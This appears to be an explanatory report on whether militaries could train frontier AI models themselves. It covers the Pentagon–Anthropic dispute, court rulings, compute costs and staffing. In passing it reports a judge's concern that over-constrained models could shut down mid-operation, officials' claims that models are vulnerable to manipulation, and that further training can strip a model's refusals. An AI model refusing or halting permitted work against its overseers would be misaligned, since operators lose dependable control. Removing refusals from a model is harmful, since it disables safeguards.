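# Could militaries build frontier AI models in-house, and what safety practice would follow?

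## What building in-house means and why militaries are considering it

A handful of companies make the most capable AI models that armed forces use. They train the models, keep the master copies and decide what each new version will and will not do. A military that trained its own model would take over those decisions and the safety work that goes with them, including dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm in fields such as hacking or weapons design. Companies publish much of that work in system cards, their reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Building models in-house became a practical question in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fell out with Anthropic, one of its main suppliers, over how it could use the company's Claude models.

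### Models, training and weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Today's frontier models grew out of large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text. They use those patterns to answer questions, write computer code and, when given access to other software, carry out long tasks with little supervision.

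Developers make such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model is given stretches of text and other data and predicts what comes next. After each attempt, the training software compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right answer more likely. Over many repetitions the model absorbs a great deal of knowledge, but it does not yet behave very consistently. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations, on answers that people or other models have graded, and on problems with checkable solutions. This stage shapes the model's skills, how it behaves and what it refuses to do. Developers also do much of their work on alignment at this stage, trying to make the model pursue what they and its legitimate users intend.

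A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has them can run the model without asking permission, copy it, and train it further, even to remove its refusals. A company that keeps its weights private can withdraw the service or switch to a different version, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

However, a model is hard to change even for a developer who holds its weights. The developer cannot delete a rule against answering certain questions, because no single line in the file contains it. Changing the behaviour takes more training. According to evidence Judge Rita Lin accepted in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic does not patch Claude like ordinary software, but trains a new model that entirely replaces the old one. The order also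 illustrates why the choice of version matters. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had a separate line, Claude Gov, for national security customers, but the agency was not using it, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to make the commercial model usable for public-health specialists.

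### Five arrangements

A military can get a frontier model in five ways, listed here from the least government control to the most.

1. Buying access. The company keeps the weights and runs the model, and the military sends it requests over a network. The company can filter the requests or cut off the service, within the limits of the contract.
2. Running a company's weights on government machines. The company hands over a finished model, and the military or one of its contractors runs it on a closed network. The company may lose any means of reaching that copy, but it still decides what the next version will be like.
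3. Further training of company or open weights. The military, or a contractor working to its orders, takes a model that somebody else pre-trained and post-trains it on its own data and to its own rules. It inherits whatever the first developer put into the model and relies on outsiders for a better one to start from.
4. Training from scratch at a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory. The state owns the laboratory and a company or university runs it, so the contractor's staff do the training while the government owns the result. A federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), a non-profit or university-run body that works for a government sponsor under a long-term agreement, could play a similar part.
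5. Training from scratch by government employees. Civil servants and service members do both stages of training themselves.

"In-house" here means that an organisation the military owns or directs trains the model, holds the weights and decides how the model behaves. Training from scratch qualifies, whether contractors or government employees do it, but buying access to a company's finished model or running that model does not. Post-training a model that someone else pre-trained is a mixed case. It does not count as building a frontier model in-house, although a military that does it faces many of the same safety questions.

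Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025, was close to the second arrangement. According to the undisputed facts in Lin's order, Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor and could not afterwards alter it, shut it down or see what users typed. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each version before approving it. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not intervene. Anthropic's usage policy was a contractual term that the company had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic therefore had little control over the installed model even before the dispute began.

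### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic was a well-established supplier by then. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the company held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military terms of use were looser than the commercial ones and permitted, for instance, offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

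In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive procurement. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, under which he might declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later remarked that these two threats rest on opposite views of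 the company.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. On weapons, Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to stay within the law would not cover them. He presented both arguments as based on a supplier's knowledge of its product's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The company also objected on principle, saying that giving up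 the limits would erode the purpose for which its founders had set it up.

Hegseth and Trump treated the dispute as a question of constitutional authority. They argued that the president and his appointees decide how the military fights, and that a company that forbids a lawful use is claiming a veto over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made a more technical case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He had two episodes in mind. In the first, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the red lines. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. Bot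 Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identified this operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government, made a more measured version of its case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what they can count on.

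It is hard to tell how far apart Anthropic and the Pentagon were on substance. Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and announced that it, too, ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "human responsibility for the use of force", a phrase close to existing Pentagon policy and weaker than Anthropic's line. OpenAI relied less on a usage policy and more on controlling the deployment. Its models would run only on cloud networks, and its own security-cleared staff would work alongside officials. The Pentagon had also offered Anthropic some of the wording it wanted, but a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Anthropic thought the text would still let officials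 set the restrictions aside when they judged it necessary. On that account, the two sides disagreed about who had final authority over the restrictions, which a change of wording could not resolve.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth made the designation under two separate laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. By then, government lawyers had backed away from the theory that the company had a back door into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining basis for the designation was that officials did not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that they had punished the company for its public criticism,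 without due process. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a contract. She struck down the section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the Pentagon remained free to buy AI from other companies.

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 25 September, a panel of that court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 definition to cover anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the "deeply sobering prospect" that over-constrained models might shut down and cause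 important operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. A lawyer for CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, argued in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority had turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers.

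The two rulings can both stand legally because the definitions differ, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. On the technical question, Lin considered the copy of Claude already on a government network, which Anthropic could not alter, while the appeals majority considered future versions. The majority wrote that Anthropic shapes each new version in training and that the Pentagon cannot make do with AI systems "trapped in amber", as Bot Mutiny quoted the opinion.

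Both descriptions are accurate, but only the appeals court's bears on in-house training. A military that holds a finished model is protected against a switch-off, but it could still fall behind or get a successor with habits it does not want. This is true whichever company trains the next version, and Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement could face the same choice between the Pentagon's terms and a designation. Taken to its conclusion, the majority's reasoning supports the government training its own models.

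Building in-house would solve only part of the problem, however. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". A model trained by government employees would be just as opaque, and the people vouching for it would have less experience doing so.

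On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. The exclusion under the 2018 law stands unless the full court intervenes.

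### Replacing one supplier with eight

On 1 May 2026, without waiting for the judges, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven firms on its secret and most highly classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that NVIDIA backs. Oracle joined a few hours later. A spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that some of the eight already had contracts and others were still settling details. Michael justified the agreements by saying that relying on any one partner is "irresponsible". They included open-source models, which he described as a new effort for the department.

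Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). All the work on Maven, the targeting and intelligence platform run by the software company Palantir, had moved months before. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He also conceded that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, regardless of the quarrel, because that model could have fallen behind its rivals.

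Michael had every reason to describe the move as a success, and not everyone accepts his account. In October, Toh and Mullins argued in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they cite of trouble removing Claude date from March, so they are weak evidence about the situation in September. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on the government's own systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The official attributed the difference to features GenAI.mil lacked, such as a way to build agents or connect the model to an inbox. A military that owned its model would still have to add such features.

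Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon if one refuses a job, fails or falls behind. It helps less if several reach the same view about what their models should not do. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and the Pentagon's current approach depends on that remaining true. Toh and Mullins, who criticize the Pentagon's dependence on industry, want the government to rebuild its own capacity to develop and maintain AI after decades of outsourcing such work. But they focus mainly on the data systems that feed the models, and they stop short of calling for a full break from commercial technology or a government frontier laboratory.

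### What NSPM-11 permits

Official US policy also stops short of calling for in-house frontier models. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets the rules for AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. It directs them to work closely with industry, make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff "without delay", and adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers. Agencies may turn to customised models or "develop AI technologies internally" only where a commercial product is unsuitable because of "security or mission limitations". They should share whatever they build this way with other agencies where possible.

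Another clause stems directly from the Anthropic affair. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which missions depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and any waiver lasts at most a year. These rules protect the system already in service but do not oblige a company to train a successor that the military would want, which was the weakness the appeals court identified three months later.

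An in-house model would avoid that weakness, and it would also remove the outside party that objected in this case. The remaining constraints would be the law and the government's own commitments, including a clause in the memorandum against unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's language on civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

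The permission to develop AI internally would cover a frontier model, but also a small program for sorting satellite images. It comes with no budget, named laboratory or capability target. The closest thing to a first step is an instruction to several officials to draw up, within 90 days, a computing roadmap that includes advanced, high-security AI facilities. Those facilities could train a government model or only run models that companies supply.

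## The computing, money and staff a frontier training run needs

Whether the high-security facilities in that roadmap could train a frontier model, or only run one, depends first on their size. Developers estimate the arithmetic in a training run with a simple rule:

*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. Tokens are the fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that the model reads. The six in the rule is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The computer does one multiplication and one addition to predict the next token, then about twice as much arithmetic to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for those the rule counts only the parameters in use. The rule also leaves out most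 of post-training.

### A worked example

Take a model that uses 2 trillion parameters per token and reads 83 trillion tokens. By the rule, its training needs about 10²⁷ operations. Suppose a military has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is roughly the speed of NVIDIA's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as their unit of computing power. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose they achieve 40% of their top speed:

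100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

That is probably too slow. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI computing, calculates that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would overtake one who started earlier.

An estimate of 10²⁷ operations is reasonable for this calculation and possibly low, though companies rarely publish enough to confirm it. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, the biggest runs of late 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁷ operations, but growth may not continue at that rate. According to Transformer's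 *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, pre-training GPT-5 would have taken 10²⁷ operations if OpenAI had kept to its old pattern of growth, but the company abandoned that pattern after GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed.

The number of chips in the example is no longer large by commercial standards. The table shows how long the same run would take on real machines if each were used for nothing else and ran at 40% utilisation. The commercial figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the government figures are based on published chip counts.

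| Machine | Owner or host | Size in H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,500,000 | 19 days |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 700,000 | 41 days |
| Solstice, Illinois (planned) | Argonne National Laboratory | about 250,000 | 4 months |
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | 130,000 | 7 months |
| Worked example | – | 100,000 | 290 days |
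| Horinger, China | Huawei | 81,000 | 1 year |
| El Capitan, California | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | about 44,000 | 1.8 years |
| Isambard-AI, England | University of Bristol | about 5,400 | over 14 years |

The times are optimistic for the government machines because they assume the machines do no other work. El Capitan was built to simulate nuclear weapons, and it would have to stop doing that for nearly two years. Commercial owners also share their sites among many jobs, but they have more than one site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind's at 1.6 million and Anthropic's at 1.2 million, with wide margins of error.

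### From chip-hours to a bill

The example uses about 690 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At those prices, the run would cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. At 20% utilisation, which is within the range they use for Chinese developers, the cost would double. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

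Other published figures are lower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* estimates that the most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That estimate covers only electricity and wear on the hardware during the run. A government that rented the hardware would also pay the owner's profit.

A military could buy its own data center instead. The New Carlisle data center cost about $35 billion and can draw 1.1 gigawatts, or around $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At those rates, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $5 billion and need about 160 megawatts, as much as a small city. Poleg gives a similar figure, over 100 megawatts, for the largest single run so far.

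The run that produces the finished model is a small part of the expense. Before it, developers generate artificial training data, train many smaller models to find out which ideas still work at a larger scale, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that about 10% of it went on the final runs of released models. Similar estimates for two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, based on what they disclosed when they went public, are 12% and 23%. If a military's spending followed the same pattern, a $1–2 billion run would imply spending very roughly $5 billion to $20 billion on computing for research and development.

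A newcomer might need less because it can read what others have published, study how their models behave, and skip experiments that others have already run. If so, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's would also be about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

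A training run can also produce a disappointing model. OpenAI is one of the world's most experienced developers, yet an Epoch analyst told Transformer he believed the company considered GPT-4.5, which it had released, worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. A government laboratory should expect at least one such result and would have to budget for another attempt.

### Set against the defence budget

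The United States budgeted roughly $1 trillion for national defence in fiscal year 2026, so it could afford a frontier programme. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The upfront cost is about 4% of one year's defence budget, or about the cost of three Ford-class aircraft carriers. A carrier lasts 50 years, but the data centre would need refitting long before a carrier of the same age had its first major overhaul, because AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

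The companies' spending is getting harder to match. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion this year. Capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, about as much as the US defence budget. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) bases that figure on the company's filing to go public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments in the same filing at roughly $800 billion. Either sum would be very large even for the Pentagon, which plans its budgets about two years ahead and needs Congress to approve them.

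Hegseth plans to draw on private investment in computing rather than compete with it. In the January 2026 AI strategy that contained his "any lawful use" order, the Department of War (2026) promised "substantial resources" for computing but gave no amount. It planned to use the "hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" already under way. The Army has similarly offered land on its bases to private data-centre developers. AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has orders to set up an "AI arsenal" of data capacity. He described its purpose as processing large amounts of data with frontier AI, which means running models. This takes far less computing in one place than training them.

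### The Energy Department and the Genesis Mission

The largest publicly owned supercomputers belong to the US Department of Energy, which also maintains the nuclear stockpile, but the department has lost its lead to private companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private AI machines had outpaced those of governments and universities, and that the performance of the leading private machines was doubling every nine months. The department's El Capitan, which entered service around the end of 2024, had about a fifth of the AI capacity of xAI's first Colossus in early 2025, and it has about 3% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

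The Genesis Mission is the Department of Energy's attempt to catch up in scientific AI. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 to link the department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data in one research platform. In *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the department set a goal of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade and promised "advanced AI technologies for national security missions". The White House added to that role in NSPM-11, directing the energy secretary to develop ways of applying AI to such missions through Genesis, including with private partners. Neither the department's announcement nor NSPM-11 mentions training a frontier model.

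A planned Department of Energy machine could nonetheless complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in four months. The machine, Solstice, was announced by NVIDIA and the department in October 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It would have 100,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. A run five times larger, in line with the trend for late 2026, would take about 19 months. Solstice is a shared scientific machine that the department is building with NVIDIA and Oracle, so a military project would need priority over all other users for that long. The project would also rely on commercial chips, because no US government plant makes AI accelerators, although the National Security Agency once had its own chip plant.

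If Solstice proved too small, the alternatives would be to build a gigawatt site, which would take about two years, or to rent capacity, which would be quicker. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from a direct competitor for up to $15 billion a year. The Pentagon could make a similar deal, although it might then be renting from one of its own AI suppliers.

### People

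A frontier company does not need a very large workforce. Anthropic had about $14 million in revenue per employee in spring 2026, which, given its sales at the time, suggests a staff of 2,000 to 3,000. The Energy Department counts about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff in its laboratories. They mainly lack experience in running a training job across 100,000 chips for months, noticing when it is going wrong, and judging which of hundreds of possible changes are worth trying.

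People who have that experience are expensive. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal civil servants, tops out just under $200,000 a year. Agencies can pay more for some scientific and technical posts. Both the January strategy and NSPM-11 direct them to use their special hiring and pay powers, but neither specifies how much they may offer. The government's Tech Force, which set out in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists, advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Meanwhile, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting AI researchers with what Epoch AI calls "enormous compensation packages". A company that earns millions of dollars per employee can easily justify such offers.

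Stanley told a conference in 2026 that he could not persuade young specialists to join the Pentagon as government employees when they could do identical work for a contractor. Patriotism helps, he said, but "the mission only goes so far". This favours a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, whose staff are outside the civil-service pay scale, though it would still have to compete for staff with companies that can offer shares.

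Security clearances further reduce the number of researchers available. Access to classified information normally requires US citizenship and a background investigation that can take many months. Many AI researchers come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo found that, of the top AI researchers working at US institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. First degrees are an imperfect guide to citizenship, and many foreign-born researchers have since become citizens, but a project restricted to people who can get a clearance quickly would still exclude a large share of the best researchers.

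A military would not need security clearances for everyone on the project. Pre-training relies mostly on public text, so an uncleared team could do it and hand the result to a cleared team for further training on secret material. But if officials classified the model's weights from the beginning, as they might for a model of great military value, anyone able to copy them would need a clearance.

NSPM-11 also gave the government's personnel director 120 days to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people outside government who would help "as needed". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the reserve's members as top experts. They could review a training plan or help in a crisis, but they could not substitute for the hundreds of people who would have to work on a model full-time for years. Many of the most likely members also work for the companies that an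 in-house model would replace.

### What classified archives add

In his January strategy, Hegseth listed "combat-proven operational data" from two decades of military and intelligence operations as one of the country's main advantages, and said that no other military could replicate it. The claim has some merit, because intelligence reports, sensor recordings, intercepted communications, maintenance logs and after-action reviews cover subjects on which the public internet has little information or is wrong. A model trained on them should be better at recognising a particular radar or following the conventions of an intelligence report. No company can get this material without the government's permission.

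But a military's own data is too small and too narrow to train a general-purpose model. If its archives held a billion pages of usable text at 500 tokens a page, that would be half a trillion tokens, or 0.6% of the 83 trillion in the worked example. Images and signals would add far more data, but they would not teach a model mathematics, programming or ordinary English. Frontier developers also make or buy much of their post-training material, and a military would have to assemble its own.

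Much of the archive is not ready to use either. Hegseth gave the services 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data and required any office that refused a request from the chief digital and AI officer to justify the refusal within a week, which suggests that data was not being shared freely. Combining the data also creates a security risk, because analysts see only the secrets their work requires, but a model trained on everything might repeat one programme's secrets to someone cleared only for another. The safest course is probably to pre-train on public data and add classified material later, in separate versions or through searches limited to what each user is cleared to see. A military could do all of that with a model someone else had pre-trained, so the archives are a better reason to customise models than to build one from scratch.

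### Catching up once and keeping up

Matching the performance of older models gets cheaper very quickly. The largest data centre at the end of 2025 could have carried out more than 20 training runs every month the size of the one for GPT-4, the best model in the world in 2023, according to Lee (2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). The first model known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, Grok 3, appeared in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A government that wanted only to reach a fixed standard could wait for the price to fall.

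Staying at the frontier is different because the best models keep improving while a military trains its own. The evaluation group METR measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks, and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. At that rate the horizon grows about sixfold in 290 days. A military that matched the best available model's design on the day it began the example run would therefore finish with a model well behind the frontier, and post-training and safety tests would take more time. The same rate would give a hundredfold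 increase over the two years it takes to build a gigawatt site, but an extrapolation that long is unreliable.

The benchmark may overstate how much the difference matters in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with figures OpenAI and Google report for their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Real research and staff work at a military headquarters are both messier than tests with checkable answers, so an in-house model a year behind on METR's scale might lose less in everyday use than the scale suggests. This supports building a modest government model more than a frontier one, because rivals' models would still be better.

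Leading companies also use their own models to build the next ones, which a newcomer cannot do. Naam cites figures from OpenAI that are large, though modest compared with the forecasts. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

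The best outside evidence on how this affects the pace comes from Anthropic, where a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the result: Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). The company's filing said only that it "may imminently" do so.

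According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. For a government hoping to build its own model, these redactions matter as much as the estimate, because they make it harder to catch up cheaply by learning from what the leaders have found.

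A military could buy the same kind of help by giving its researchers commercial AI agents. This is the most promising answer to its shortage of staff, and it would raise a small team's output. However, the team would get only the models that companies choose to sell, sometimes months after the companies' own researchers began using them. It would also rely on those companies' tools while trying to become independent of them.

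An in-house model that arrived late would fail to meet Hegseth's own standard. He wrote in January that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old", and ordered that the latest commercial models reach users within 30 days of public release. An in-house programme could meet that standard only by producing a new frontier model several times a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1–2 billion would cost $12–25 billion two years later.

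Epoch AI argues that, unless AI greatly speeds up the economy, the leading developers may within a few years be using so much of the world's supply of AI chips that they cannot keep growing at that rate. A slowdown would make it easier for a government to catch up, but the companies would still lead in staff and methods. Progress could also stay fast with fewer new chips if AI-driven research continued to accelerate.

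### China, Britain and France

China has the money and engineers but is short of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s at a cost of $6.4 billion and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. Per unit of computing, it costs about 60% more than New Carlisle and uses at least a third more power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Either Horinger or Alibaba's Zhangbei could still complete the example run within about a year. The food-delivery company Meituan says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

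A single large model is within China's reach. Making enough chips to keep training new ones is harder, mainly because China is short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Importing chips could ease the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep US export controls, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing than its own factories could supply before 2028 or 2029. A Chinese military programme would have to take its share from the companies already competing for those chips.

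Britain and France each spend roughly $65 billion to $85 billion a year on defence. Either could rent the machines for a $1–2 billion run, but the $5–20 billion of research around it would take between a sixteenth and nearly a third of the annual defence budget, and a gigawatt site would cost about half of that budget. Suitable sites are beginning to appear in Europe, but largely for American customers. At Sines in Portugal, the data-centre company Nscale is installing chips for Microsoft, and Epoch AI expects the site to grow from 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 to 470,000 by autumn 2027.

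A realistic target for these countries is an older generation of frontier model. Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine, would need more than 14 years to complete the example run, but only about four months for a run the size of GPT-4's. Either country would get a better model sooner by starting from one with open weights.

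## Routes to a military-owned model and who has taken them

According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" (large language models) and spoke of bringing them into government-owned environments. Headlines in March 2026 based on his remarks suggested that the Pentagon had begun building its own replacement for Claude. But a government can own the environment, meaning the computers and network on which a model runs, and still buy the model.

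Stanley's other remarks also fit a purchase better than a training programme. He expected to need more than a month to start moving off Anthropic's products and described efforts to install a different model. Purchases followed, and by September other companies' models had taken over most of Claude's classified work. At the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, from OpenAI, and Grok for Government, from Starshield AI, to its GenAI.mil platform, which had offered only Google's Gemini. An official said the department wanted to avoid being locked in to one vendor, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Stanley's office became the "Super Intelligence Office" in November, but the Pentagon said that only the name had changed, according to *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026).

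The headlines therefore overstated the evidence. Without training a model from scratch, a military can still get one that it partly owns or controls, and several have tried.

### Adapting open weights

A military that downloads an open-weight model can run it on an isolated network and train it further on its own documents, but this training can weaken safeguards the military meant to keep. The military does not get the original training data or the people who made the model.

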